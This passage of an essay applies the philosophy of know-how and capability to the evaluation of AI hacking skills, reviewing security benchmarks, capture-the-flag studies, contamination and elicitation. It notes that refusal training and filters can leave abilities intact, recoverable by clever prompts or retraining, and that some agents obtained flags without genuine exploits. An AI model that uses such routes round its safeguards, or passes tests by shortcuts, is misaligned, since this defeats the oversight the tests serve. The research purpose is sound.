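In 2001 Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who also holds that knowledge can't be broken down into simpler parts, argued that know-how is knowledge of a fact after all. They started from grammar. Someone who knows where to find an Italian newspaper knows a fact that answers the question "where could I find one?", and "knows how" looks like the same construction. So a person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows an answer to "how could I ride one?" One answer is enough, just as someone with a single recipe knows how to make pasta. In the simplified version that *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* gives, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle exactly when two conditions hold:

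- there is some method that she knows to be one by which she herself could ride, and
- she knows this "under a practical mode of presentation".

Stanley and Williamson need the second condition to handle cases like this one. A swimming instructor points at someone in the pool and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes this, and it is true, but she would still drown. On their account, she knows the fact only as an onlooker, and to know how to swim she would have to know it in a practical way.

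Many philosophers find this condition obscure, or suspect that it brings know-how back under another name. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it doesn't solve the problem. Stanley later proposed instead that the beginner needs to know that this is a way to swim given the beginner's present physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Glick with a variant of the case that counts against this answer. A good swimmer forgets how to swim, although her body hasn't changed. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim, even now, but she would still drown.

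Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the practical condition by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest steps the machine can carry out. On this account, people know a way of doing something practically if they can break it down into steps they can already perform, which implies that they can do the whole task. A model with practical knowledge of a break-in would need a plan broken down into commands it could write correctly, so a plan with "gain access" as one of its steps wouldn't count.

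The grammatical argument is harder to defend outside English. Russian has a separate verb for practical know-how, and a Russian speaker can use this verb and the ordinary one to say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano but doesn't know how to do it. Intellectualists reply that the first half of the sentence means only that John knows how people play, which he could know without being able to play himself. Saying that a model knows how to hack is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean that the model knows how hackers work or that it can hack.

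Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, doubts that studying phrases like "knows how" and "knows that" will be of much use. Her puppy, Rasteau, has learned to sit on command. People can say that he knows how to sit when told or that he knows that he should, and mean the same thing. Nobody concludes that he has grasped a true proposition. Tanney thinks Ryle used "knowing how" and "knowing that" as technical terms for one argument, and that later philosophers went wrong by treating them as names for two types of knowledge.

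### The pianist, the ski instructor and the smoker

Several standard examples are meant to show that someone can know how to do something without being able to do it. Stanley and Williamson say that a pianist who loses her arms in a car accident still knows how to play the piano but is no longer able to. Another example is a ski instructor who knows how to do a difficult stunt and can teach it but can't perform it. If they are right about both, know-how is not the same thing as ability.

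Their opponents distinguish a general ability from being able to do something in one's present circumstances. The pianist keeps her general ability to play, but can't use it in her present circumstances because she has no arms. A cook would still know how to make a Christmas pudding after an explosion destroyed all the world's sugar. The instructor is different, since there may be no circumstances in which the instructor lands the stunt. The opponents say the instructor knows how one does it in general, but it isn't clear that the instructor knows how to do it personally.

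A person can also have the ability without the know-how. In an example from Katherine Hawley, Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Whenever she smokes, she taps on her cigarette packet without noticing. Joe doesn't mind the smoke but can't stand the tapping. Susie annoys Joe whenever she tries, but she doesn't know how to annoy him, because she succeeds by tapping, which she doesn't intend to do. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that a person who does something intentionally knows how to do it. Many also accept the converse, that a person who knows how to do something has the ability to do it intentionally. The pianist example is the main difficulty for this second claim.

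### Three models

Suppose a model explains a type of flaw clearly and accurately, including how attackers have used it, but its exploits never work. Ryle would compare it to the coached chess player. He would grant it a different skill, since he thought giving good advice takes its own abilities, including abstracting and expressing oneself. Stanley and Williamson could say that the model knows a way to exploit the flaw only as an onlooker, like the beginner at the pool. Both sides would deny that it knows how to write the exploit, at least in the sense that matters here. The model's explanation could still put a program at risk, because someone who reads it may be able to write a working exploit, just as a ski instructor's pupils may well learn the stunt.

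Claude Opus 5 came somewhere near this in the Anthropic test described at the start, where it found flaws about as often as Mythos 5.1 but took control of the program much less often. However, finding a flaw in unfamiliar code is also a skill, so the result shows a gap between two skills rather than between facts and skill.

A second model writes exploits that work but gives vague or wrong explanations of them. Ryle wouldn't conclude from the explanations that it lacks know-how. He thought people must be able to do a thing before anyone can extract the rules for it: "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." Intellectualists needn't conclude this either, since knowing a way practically doesn't require putting it into words. But the model might be like Susie, who has a reliable ability without know-how. According to Carter and Czarnecki, in *(Anti)-Anti-Intellectualism and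 the Sufficiency Thesis*, it has become a popular strategy to use such cases against philosophers who hold that know-how depends on ability.

A tester could find out which it is. Suppose the exploit works because of a side effect of a step that the model included for another reason. The tester could change the target so that the side effect no longer occurs, but leave in place everything that the model's explanation relies on. A model in Susie's position would fail and keep trying the same thing. A model that noticed the failure, worked out why the exploit had worked before and repaired it would be doing what Ryle's recruit learns to do. Repeating the original test couldn't distinguish the two, because a model in Susie's position would pass every time.

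The third model has no tools. It can write an exploit as text, but it has no scaffold for running the exploit, reading the error and trying again, a process human testers also depend on. It is in the same situation as the pianist. Both sides would agree that it knows how to hack, but Stanley and Williamson would say that it isn't able to, while their opponents would say that it has the general ability and lacks the circumstances to use it.

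It is hard to establish that a model without tools is in the pianist's situation, because she had played in public for years and the model has no such record. The natural test is to attach a scaffold and see whether the model succeeds, and some definitions of capability depend on what a model would do under conditions like these. The test could mislead in two ways. If the scaffold contains ready-made exploits, it supplies the skill as well as the means to use it. If the model succeeds only after developers train it further on hacking, it is more like a person who can't swim but could learn.

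Ryle and his opponents end up describing all three models in much the same way. *Ryle vs. intellectualism* (Brandt, 2025) similarly concludes that the contrast between the two positions is less clear than people assume. Brandt mostly blames Stanley and Williamson for failing to give a clear and meaningful account of know-how, and traces this failure to a method of philosophical analysis that Ryle also used early in his career and later abandoned. For someone testing a model, whether the test can tell the three models apart matters more than which theory is true.

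### What written examinations measure

Security professionals often earn certificates by passing written exams, so similar questions are a natural way to test models. Multiple-choice questions are easy to use because a computer can mark them and nobody has to build a system for the model to attack.

In *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built an unusually careful test called CSEBenchmark. They merged three public study guides for security work into a list of 345 topics, and had two practitioners sort the topics by the kind of mastery each requires. In their sorting, 121 topics mainly need memory (of the status codes that websites return, for example), 136 need an understanding of how something works, and 88 need practice, such as using Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions from reference material on each topic. People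 with security expertise spent 672 hours checking the questions and another 100 correcting them, which left 11,050. Nearly three quarters of these were on the practical topics, because the manuals for tools and programming languages are so long.

Wang and colleagues tested twelve models. Three were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The other nine had open weights: three versions each of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, one Mixtral model from the French company Mistral, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. To be marked correct on a question, a model had to give the right answer five times out of five, and do so again with the right option in each of the four positions. Wang and colleagues asked each question in three ways and counted the best result.

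GPT-4o scored highest, at 85.42%, just ahead of DeepSeek-V3 at 84.92%. GPT-4o got about 95% on the questions that needed memory or understanding and about 82% on the practical ones. The smallest Llama model's score fell from about 80% on the first kind to 43% on the second. On 29 topics, no model reached 80%, and 24 of those topics were practical, mostly involving specialised security tools. The models did much better on everyday commands, which Wang and colleagues attribute to how often these appear in training text. R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did worse than V3, the model DeepSeek developed it from.

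Wang and colleagues call the weakness a gap in procedural knowledge. But on a question about a tool, the model has to pick the right command from four options, and it never runs anything. Ryle's weak chess player could do well on such a test. In Ryle's terms, even the best scores on the practical topics are evidence that a model knows facts about procedures.

The strict marking does catch one of the failures Ryle had in mind. He distinguished "museum" from "workshop" possession of a fact. Someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley from a list, but can't use it to work out another distance or correct somebody's wrong estimate, has only the museum kind. On a fairly simple question about securing a login system, models often changed their answer when the options were reordered, which suggests that they didn't firmly know the fact, let alone how to use it.

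One of the results favours the intellectualist. When Wang and colleagues gave models the knowledge they lacked, this corrected up to 84% of their earlier mistakes on three other security tests. Ryle wouldn't have been surprised that facts helped, since he thought rules and maxims are useful to the half-trained. But these models gained a good deal from the facts they were given, unlike Ryle's chess player, who gained nothing from rules and maxims.

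*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tests models on questions modelled on real certificates. The questions came from websites where candidates share examination questions, and the researchers removed duplicates and doubtful answers by hand. The set has 200 questions from Cisco's networking certificates, 141 on configuring the products of the security company Fortinet, 43 on the general principles of protecting industrial control systems, and 53 on IEC 62443, a formal standard for securing such systems. The researchers added two older academic tests for comparison. The models ranged from small open-weights ones to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Kimi K2. Each model saw five worked examples before each question and had to pick all the right options and no wrong ones. No people took the test. The researchers used 80%, a typical pass mark for such certificates,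 to represent a human expert.

The leading models passed the Cisco questions, and many of them passed the general industrial ones. The best score on the Fortinet questions was 62.4%. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed on IEC 62443, with 43 of 53 answers right (81%). One fewer would have been a fail, so the single pass is weak evidence. The later Claude 4.5 Sonnet did worse. Keppler and colleagues suggest that the models did worse on the specialised material because their training text contains less of it.

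These models are a year or more old, so their scores may not describe today's models. The design of the tests also limits what even a perfect score could show. Because the Cisco and Fortinet questions came from public websites, some may have been in a model's training data, and the model could have learned the answers without learning the subject. Keppler and colleagues removed the drag-and-drop questions and those with images, and they warn that practical configuration tasks are underrepresented. A model that answered everything correctly might still fail to notice, during an attack on a real network, that a fact it knew was relevant. It might also be unable to recover when a command failed, or to keep track of what it had tried.

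A low exam score doesn't mean that a model can't hack, either. Knowing the menus of one company's firewall has little to do with finding a flaw in a different program, and a system with a search tool can look the menus up. Practical tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, directly test whether a model can break into a system. But a failure doesn't show what the model lacked, which is one reason Wang and colleagues give for using an exam.

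## When does a model have a capability, and which results show it?

A capture-the-flag exercise shows whether one model, with one scaffold, found the flag on one target. Testers usually want to draw a broader conclusion, that the model can or can't hack. Whether the result supports that conclusion depends on what it means for a model to have a capability, which people who build tests rarely define. Harding and Sharadin (2024) try to define it in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, starting from a long philosophical debate about what it means to say that a person is able to do something.

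### From one success to a definition

Harding and Sharadin use "model" for the trained network alone. They treat everything else that affects the output as background conditions, including the wording of the request, the rule for picking the next token, the scaffold and any filters. In their hypothetical example, someone tests whether a man named Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. The tester has to choose the vases, decide what counts as a right answer, and set conditions such as the lighting, how long Kevin may look and whether he may pick a vase up.

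The crudest test would be to hand Kevin one vase and conclude that he has the ability if he gets it right and lacks it if he doesn't. The equivalent for a model would be one attempt at one hacking task.

But Kevin might have guessed. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of printing a working exploit for any program, but it clearly can't hack. So the evidence for an ability should be stronger the more reliably someone succeeds over a range of cases. Harding and Sharadin don't put a figure on "reliably", because it depends on the ability, and with a harmful one people may worry about a single success. This is often true of hacking, where even an unreliable model can be dangerous. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred, and the attempts are independent, somebody who can make 300 attempts has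 a 95% chance of at least one success.

Kevin might also fail for reasons unrelated to vases, such as tiredness or a dark room. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, its use on a given occasion. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a child who fails a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs only because she didn't follow the wording of the question. Similarly, a model with no training in answering questions may be unable to reply in the format a test requires, yet still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Harding and Sharadin add that worked examples in the prompt, a different way of sampling tokens and even a different way of splitting the text into tokens can all raise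 a model's score. The weights stay the same, so it would be odd to say that the model gained an ability each time.

Those two points together lead to the definition that Harding and Sharadin call orthodox. They think it is what most machine-learning researchers have in mind:

*A model can do X if, and only if, there are some background conditions in which it reliably does X.*

The orthodox definition handles lucky guesses and dark rooms, but Harding and Sharadin still reject it because someone can succeed reliably by coincidence. Kevin may have seen all these vases before and memorised which are genuine. Or he may be sorting them by wear, and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. For a model, suppose someone tells it to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. It will give the right answer every time without adding the numbers. Under the orthodox definition,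 that prompt is as good a background condition as any other. In hacking, the equivalent would be a prompt that contains the flag or a scaffold that contains the finished exploit.

Models can also succeed by coincidence in real tests. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers wrote examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, BERT did much worse.

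### Adding "if it tried"

An old idea in philosophy is that someone is able to do something if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt it to models:

*A model can do X if, and only if, there are some background conditions in which this reliably holds: if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds in doing X.*

They say that a model "tries" to do X when its output is directed at X, without meaning that it has a will or an intention. A model can try in this sense and fail.

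They also propose testing whether an output is directed at X by changing the input. The output counts as directed at X if it changes when the tester changes something that matters to X, and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. If a model is really adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "+" becomes "plus". The model ordered to say 57 will still say 57 when 23 becomes 24. A model ordered to name a random number between 50 and 60 might say 57 by luck, but it is unlikely to say 57 again when "+" becomes "plus".

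To test whether a model in a hacking task is attacking the particular program it was given, a tester could repair the program's flaw and put a different one somewhere else. The model should then send a different exploit. If the tester only renames the variables, the exploit should stay the same. A model that sends the original exploit to the repaired program was probably repeating something rather than attacking that program. A model that picks tokens partly at random will word its exploit differently on every run, so it would make more sense to compare which flaw the exploits use than to compare their text.

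Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and produce many tasks that call for it.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Run the model on every task.
4. Use a test fixed in advance to check which outputs were directed at X, and throw away the rest.
5. If there is a set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the tasks it tried, conclude that it can do X. If there is none, conclude that it can't.

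Step 4 removes successes that came from memory or a shortcut, as well as refusals. Harding and Sharadin use this to explain what safety training does. Training a model to refuse makes it try less often, but usually has little effect on how often its attempts succeed, and a cleverly worded prompt or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. Filters don't change the model itself, so on this definition the model behind Fable keeps whatever abilities the product's filters block.

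The definition works poorly for a model that never tries. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt an attack. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem and suggest amending the definition to require that the model have a real probability of doing something that would lead to X. Such a model would appear harmless however it was prompted, but if its weights are open, anyone who downloads it can train it again. If very little training brings the ability back, Harding and Sharadin count that as indirect evidence that the model had it all along.

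### What the perturbation test cannot decide

The test can't distinguish between different abilities that produce the same behaviour, as Harding and Sharadin accept. One system might understand a program, while another has learned the statistics of programs so well that it gives the same answers under every change anyone can make. Most of the dispute about whether models know anything is about such differences, so the test won't settle it.

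A tester may also not know which changes to a task matter. Almost any change to a sentence changes its correct translation, but it is hard to know how much a security task must be rewritten before a model can no longer rely on something it has seen.

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) took 16 capture-the-flag tasks written in Python and produced 24 versions of each, including the original. Every version of a task had the same flaw, so the same basic attack worked on all of them. The researchers renamed variables, added loops that never run, inserted pointless functions and comments, and combined these changes. For the harshest versions, they used a program that scrambles code by encrypting its text and compressing the result. They tested nine models from 2025, some in two settings, and gave each five runs at every version.

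Adding only comments or only useless functions hardly affected the models' scores, which stayed at about 94% or more. With all the additions combined, the score fell to 64%, and to 56% when the variables were also renamed. On scrambled programs, it was between 23% and 29%.

Scrambling a program leaves the exploit the same but makes the task harder, because the solver must also unscramble the code. A human expert would also need longer and might give up. So although the models may have been able to solve these tasks only when the code looked familiar, it isn't clear that scrambling is a change that "doesn't matter" to hacking. The results for small changes are easier to interpret. They are evidence against the models relying on particular variable names, but a model could still have recognised an old puzzle under its new names and remembered how people solve it. Honarvar and colleagues kept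 the flaw fixed throughout, so they tested only half of what Harding and Sharadin ask for. The other half would be to change the flaw and see whether the attack changes with it.

The test can also give a different answer from the definition. Suppose Susie is trying to annoy Joe by smoking, but he is annoyed by her tapping on the cigarette packet instead. If Joe went deaf, the tapping would no longer annoy him, but Susie would go on smoking in exactly the same way, so the test would wrongly suggest that she had never been trying to annoy him. Harding and Sharadin say that the test is only one way of applying their definition, and that some cases may require looking inside the model.

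Another question is how many successes are enough to show a capability. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that competence covers a whole family of problems that follow the same rule, whatever their size or phrasing. They gave models lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether one person was in front of another. Each problem also had a second version with the same answer but some statements reversed ("Bob is behind Amy"). With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original versions right, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of the pairs. GPT-5.4, with the setting for long reasoning, was almost perfect up to that length. At 2,048 people, it got 94% of the original versions right but only 65% of the reworded ones.

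Jiang and Zhai conclude that a test can show a lack of competence but never prove competence, since nobody can run every problem in the family. Comparing pairs is useful because the 77.5% average doesn't show that the model often changes its answer when only the phrasing changes. Their standard seems too strict, though, because a person who worked through a thousand statements would also make some mistakes, and nobody would conclude that the person didn't understand "in front of". Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance was meant to allow for such mistakes. Harding and Sharadin require only reliable success, which is closer to how people talk about ability.

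### An invented example

The definitions can lead to different conclusions from the same results. In a made-up example, a tester gives a model 100 published security tasks, one attempt each, and it succeeds at 90. The tester then writes 100 new variants that the model can't have seen. It succeeds at 30 of these, tries and fails at 30, and in the other 40 it refuses or writes something unrelated to the task. Suppose "reliably" means at least 80% of the time.

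| How the tester judges | Success rate | Can the model hack? |
|---|---|---|
| One published task, run once | 9 in 10 chance of success | Probably "yes" |
| One new task, run once | 3 in 10 chance of success | Probably "no" |
| All 200 attempts together | 60% | No |
| Orthodox definition, published tasks | 90% | Yes |
| Orthodox definition, new tasks | 30% | Not in these conditions |
| Conditional definition, new tasks it tried | 50% | Not in these conditions |

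Two testers who each ran a single task could easily get opposite answers. The orthodox definition gives a clear "yes" on the published tasks, where the model succeeded reliably. Someone who accepts the conditional definition would first check whether those successes came from attacking the programs. If the tester changes the flaws and the model mostly keeps sending the original exploits, those successes don't count, and the answer depends on the 60 new tasks the model tried, of which it solved 30.

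A supporter of the orthodox definition could fairly reply that the tester should have used new tasks from the start. Using them does remove much of the disagreement. On the new tasks, the two definitions differ only over the 40 that the model refused or answered irrelevantly, and only if the tester can't find a prompt that gets the model to attempt them. The orthodox definition allows the tester to use such a prompt if one exists. Had the model attempted all 100 new tasks, it would have solved between 30 and 70, depending on how it did on those 40.

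The 50% figure is uncertain. With only 60 tries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 63%. The 40 excluded tasks may also differ from the rest, for instance if the model refused those that looked most like real attacks. And an irrelevant output can be a failed attempt, since a model that has no idea how to begin may go off topic. If 20 of the 40 were like that, they should count as failures, and the rate would be 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. Excluding outputs can therefore make a weak model look better than it is. In the extreme case, a model that tries two tasks out of a hundred and solves both scores 100%. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries only a narrow range of tasks.

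The 80% threshold also matters. If 50% were enough, the model would pass on all 200 attempts together and barely pass on the new tasks it tried, but it would still fail on the new tasks as a whole. Someone who reports only "the model can hack" or "the model can't" leaves out the choice of tasks, the treatment of refusals and the threshold, any of which could reverse the answer.

### Average scores and hidden abilities

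*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, as a measuring instrument. A score alone shows only how a model did on those tasks. To conclude that it would do equally well on other tasks of the same kind, a tester must assume that the test tasks are independent of the model (so they can't have been used to train it), that they are a random sample of that kind of task, and that there are enough of them. Concluding that the model is good at hacking in general requires more, including reasons to think that the tasks cover the important parts of hacking and that similar tests would give similar results.

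Researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, by collecting new pictures in the same way as the original team. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but the best models were still the best, which shows that a benchmark's ranking of models can sometimes carry over to new data even when their scores don't.

Even if all those assumptions hold, "how good is the model?" can mean different things. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, compare several answers, most of which come from psychologists who study tests for people. The simplest is classical test theory, in which

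φ = θ + ε.

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true score and ε is random error that averages to zero. Nearly everyone who reports a benchmark result uses this theory without naming it. Under this theory, a model's capability is its average success rate over the tasks, with every task counting equally.

The average score therefore depends on the mix of tasks. In the invented example, the model averaged 60% on 100 published tasks and 100 new ones. The same model would average 75% with 150 published tasks and 50 new ones, and 45% with 50 published and 150 new.

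In item response theory, the ability is a hidden quantity that makes success on each task more or less likely:

P(success on task i) = σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Now θ stands for the ability itself, and it can be any number, positive or negative. It can also be a list of several abilities. bᵢ reflects how difficult task i is, and aᵢ how sharply the task separates strong solvers from weak ones. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines capability similarly, as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks, where having more of it always makes success more likely.

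Two models with the same average score can have different values of θ. Suppose task A separates solvers sharply (a = 2), task B hardly does (a = 0.5), and b is zero for both. One model solves only A and another solves only B. Both average 50%, but the best-fitting θ is about +0.86 for the first model and −0.86 for the second. The formula then gives the first model an 85% chance on tasks like A, and the second 15%. Two tasks are too few for a real estimate of ability, but the same thing happens with two hundred.

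Jo and Wilson found milder versions of this when they tested seven small open-weights models on eight kinds of question. The two methods mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one model had the same accuracy on two kinds of question, and its estimated ability was lower on one of them because the questions of that kind were easier.

The hidden-ability formula doesn't protect against memorised answers. If a tester bases each task's difficulty on how often human hackers solve it, a model that remembers the solutions to some very hard published tasks will get a very high θ, higher than its average would suggest.

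Jo and Wilson's broader complaint is that all these theories assume that mistakes are mostly random. People get tired or misread a question, and over many questions this evens out. Models make mistakes that depend systematically on the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings and the text that came before. In the simplest theory, a more realistic formula for one task would be

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(wording) + r(settings) + g(surrounding text) + εᵢ.

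If a benchmark has only one wording for each task, running it a thousand times won't remove the error that comes from that wording. The tester also has to vary the wording, and even then has to assume the versions are typical of how people would phrase the task.

Other theories divide ability into skills. In one of them, a test-taker who has every skill a task needs succeeds with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip, and one who lacks any of those skills succeeds with probability g, by guessing or using a shortcut. This suits hacking fairly well, since taking over a machine requires both finding a flaw and exploiting it. But researchers have to decide which skills each task needs, and their choice affects the result. Jo and Wilson got a markedly higher estimate of models' social reasoning from the same answers when they allowed that missing world knowledge might explain some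 of the errors.

Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to state what a higher score is supposed to mean, what skills the tasks require and which conditions they held fixed, and to check whether the conclusion holds under a different theory. They don't claim that one theory is right. Some engineers would answer that a benchmark is only a quick way to tell whether a change helped, and that an average is fine for that. Jo and Wilson don't object to quick checks, but they worry that people later quote the same averages as facts about what a model can do.

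### Whether a hacking test measures hacking

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. If someone tests Kevin only on vases from the Yuan dynasty, even a brilliant result is little evidence of his ability with Ming vases, unless the two are similar enough. Harding and Sharadin list some signs of validity: the test looks like a sensible test of the ability, agrees with other tests of it, differs from tests of other abilities, and resembles the situations in which the ability will matter. Capture-the-flag tasks look like sensible tests of hacking, but they resemble real attacks less closely, because somebody has put the flaw there on purpose and the solver knows there is one.

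In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), Freiesleben compares three accounts of what makes a test valid:

- On the causal account of the psychologist Denny Borsboom, the ability must really exist inside the test-taker and must cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is hard to defend for language models, because researchers have so far found inner mechanisms mostly for narrow things such as addition or a particular landmark.
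- On the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, what counts is whether the evidence supports the particular conclusion that somebody draws from the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka used this account for benchmarks. Freiesleben's complaint is that it doesn't help much in working out what a complex ability is.
- On the account that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, an ability gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations between that ability, other abilities and things that people can observe.

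Freiesleben recommends the third. A researcher would first draw up the network, stating which narrow tasks make up the ability and which other abilities should go along with it. The researcher would then test each narrow task, combine the results into a score for the whole ability, and compare that score, across many models, with scores for other abilities. The scores should rise and fall together where the network predicts a connection, and not elsewhere. If the results don't fit, either a test or the network is wrong, and there is no simple way to tell which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because benchmark design is still immature.

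Freiesleben works this out for reasoning, for which psychologists have a well-tested theory of how human abilities are related. Hacking would need its own network of abilities, which might include finding flaws, writing exploits and moving from one machine to the next, with close links to reading and writing code. In an Anthropic test, Claude Opus 5 found flaws as often as Mythos 5.1 but took control far less often. This suggests that finding flaws and writing exploits should be treated as separate abilities, although the comparison covers only two models.

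This idea is hard to apply to language models because newer models tend to be better than older ones at almost everything, so their scores for hacking, law and poetry may all rise together. A correlation between hacking and programming scores would then prove very little, and it would be hard to find an ability that doesn't correlate with hacking scores. Comparing models of similar general strength would help. A network is still useful before anyone calculates a correlation, because the tester has to write down what "hacking" includes. A benchmark made up entirely of code-breaking puzzles might produce a respectable average while leaving out most of what an intruder does.

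### When the answers are in the training data

Many capture-the-flag tasks come from public competitions, and people who solve them often publish their solutions. A model may have read these during training, which researchers call contamination. Harding and Sharadin mention a team that found GPT-4 had largely memorised a set of questions on cause and effect. Researchers can check for this by giving a model the first part of a test item and seeing whether it can supply the rest. That can reveal memorisation but can't rule it out, since a model may remember the trick behind a task without being able to recite the text.

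*CTFusion* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the D-CIPHER scaffold, on a well-known collection of capture-the-flag tasks, with and without an instruction not to use prior knowledge of the particular assignment. With the instruction, the models' successes fell from 49 out of 360 (13.6%) to 35 (9.7%). The researchers take this as a sign that a good part of the original score came from remembered or looked-up solutions. They may be right, but a difference of 14 successes could partly be luck, and the instruction might also have discouraged the models from using ordinary knowledge. The study also found that models solved 14.4% of the tasks in the old collection and 6.3% of those in live competitions. Live tasks may be harder, so remembered or looked-up solutions needn't explain the whole gap.

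Another way is to look at how a model got each flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines the complete records of 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, on 240 tasks from four collections. Two language models, GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 (one of the six tested), labelled every step and judged whether the tested model had attacked the target before the flag appeared. Security researchers rechecked 92 of the cases and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that no exploit had taken place.

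Depending on the collection, the records showed a real exploit behind only 62% to 87% of the flags. When Milner and colleagues counted only those, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%, and the models' ranking changed considerably. They also tried to find the doubtful flags with less work, by looking at the command that first revealed each one. This hardly worked, because the same command can be legitimate analysis in one task and, in another, a way to read a flag that someone left exposed.

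Memory seems to have played a fairly small part. People examined all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and found that the model had worked out the flag in 115 and recalled it from training in nine. So most of the doubtful flags came from tasks that gave the flag away too easily. The lower scores are also a little too low, because a model that breaks a cipher in its reasoning, without running anything, has arguably solved the task. The check can only detect a model that remembers the flag itself. If a model remembered the technique from a published solution and carried it out step by step, its record would be full of genuine exploits.

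Whether remembering counts as cheating depends on what the test is for. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin working for an auctioneer who sells only vases that Kevin has already seen. He can do this job even though he can't detect forgeries in general. Many real computers run software with published flaws that their owners haven't fixed. A model that remembers thousands of published exploits is dangerous to these computers even if it could never find a new one. In the invented example, the 90% score on published tasks might be the best available guide to that danger, and the results on the new variants would be a better guide to what the model could do to a program whose flaws nobody has described.

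### Whether "capability" is a mental word too

Some people prefer the word "capabilities" because it lets them avoid deciding whether a model knows or understands anything. But Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability refers to "trying" and to outputs "directed at" something, which sounds like the vocabulary the word was meant to replace. Bender and Inie would object to the definition even without those phrases, because they also object to the word "capabilities".

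"Able" is easier to defend than "trying", because people often use it about things without minds. Harding and Sharadin's examples are enzymes that are not able to digest certain proteins and warmer air that is able to hold more moisture. They say it doesn't matter whether what a model does is properly called "trying". By the standard of the perturbation test, a pocket calculator tries to add, but anyone who finds this absurd can use the test without the word. Instead of "the model tried to hack the program and succeeded", a tester could write that the model's exploit worked, changed when the flaw changed, and stayed the same when only the names changed.

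Freiesleben replies more generally that words for capabilities are justified because they help people describe and predict what models do, and that using them doesn't commit anyone to a particular thing inside the model. But Freiesleben also warns that people understand a word like "reasoning" as they would if it described a person, and so assume the model has other abilities that a person who reasons well would have. A definition in a philosophy paper won't stop newspaper readers from doing the same with "tries to hack", so Bender and Inie have a good case about what to write in public.

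Avoiding mental words altogether can lead to mistakes too. Van Duijn and colleagues describe two opposite errors. One is reading human traits into a model's output too easily. The other is dismissing an ability because the model doesn't exercise it as a human would, or because it falls short of a standard that people wouldn't meet either. A tester who thinks programs don't try, and so won't distinguish "didn't try" from "couldn't", will count refusals as inability and underrate the model.

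Harding and Sharadin leave open whether explaining an output by what it is directed at must ultimately rest on some inner state of the model. If it must, researchers would have to look for that state and test whether altering it alters the behaviour. Researchers have begun to do this with small models and narrow tasks, but van Duijn and colleagues found almost no such research on models that work through a scaffold, which is how models hack.

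## Can a model be able to do more than its outputs show?

When a model fails a hacking test, it may lack the ability, or the test may not have brought the ability out. Elicitation is the work of bringing an ability out. It includes how testers word the task, which tools they provide, how long the model may work and how often it may try again. Changing any of these can greatly change a model's score while its weights stay the same, so a failure is usually weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a success is that it has one.

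### Answers that a model recognises but never gives

The most direct way to find something that a model's outputs don't show is to look inside the model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did this with facts, which are easier to check than skills. They asked three small open-weights models roughly 1,700 questions with one right answer that is hard to guess, such as who someone married or which company made a product. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from each model and added the right answer if the model hadn't given it. Another language model marked every answer right or wrong.

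They then paired each right answer (there can be several wordings) with each wrong one and gave every answer a score. Their measure of knowledge is

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

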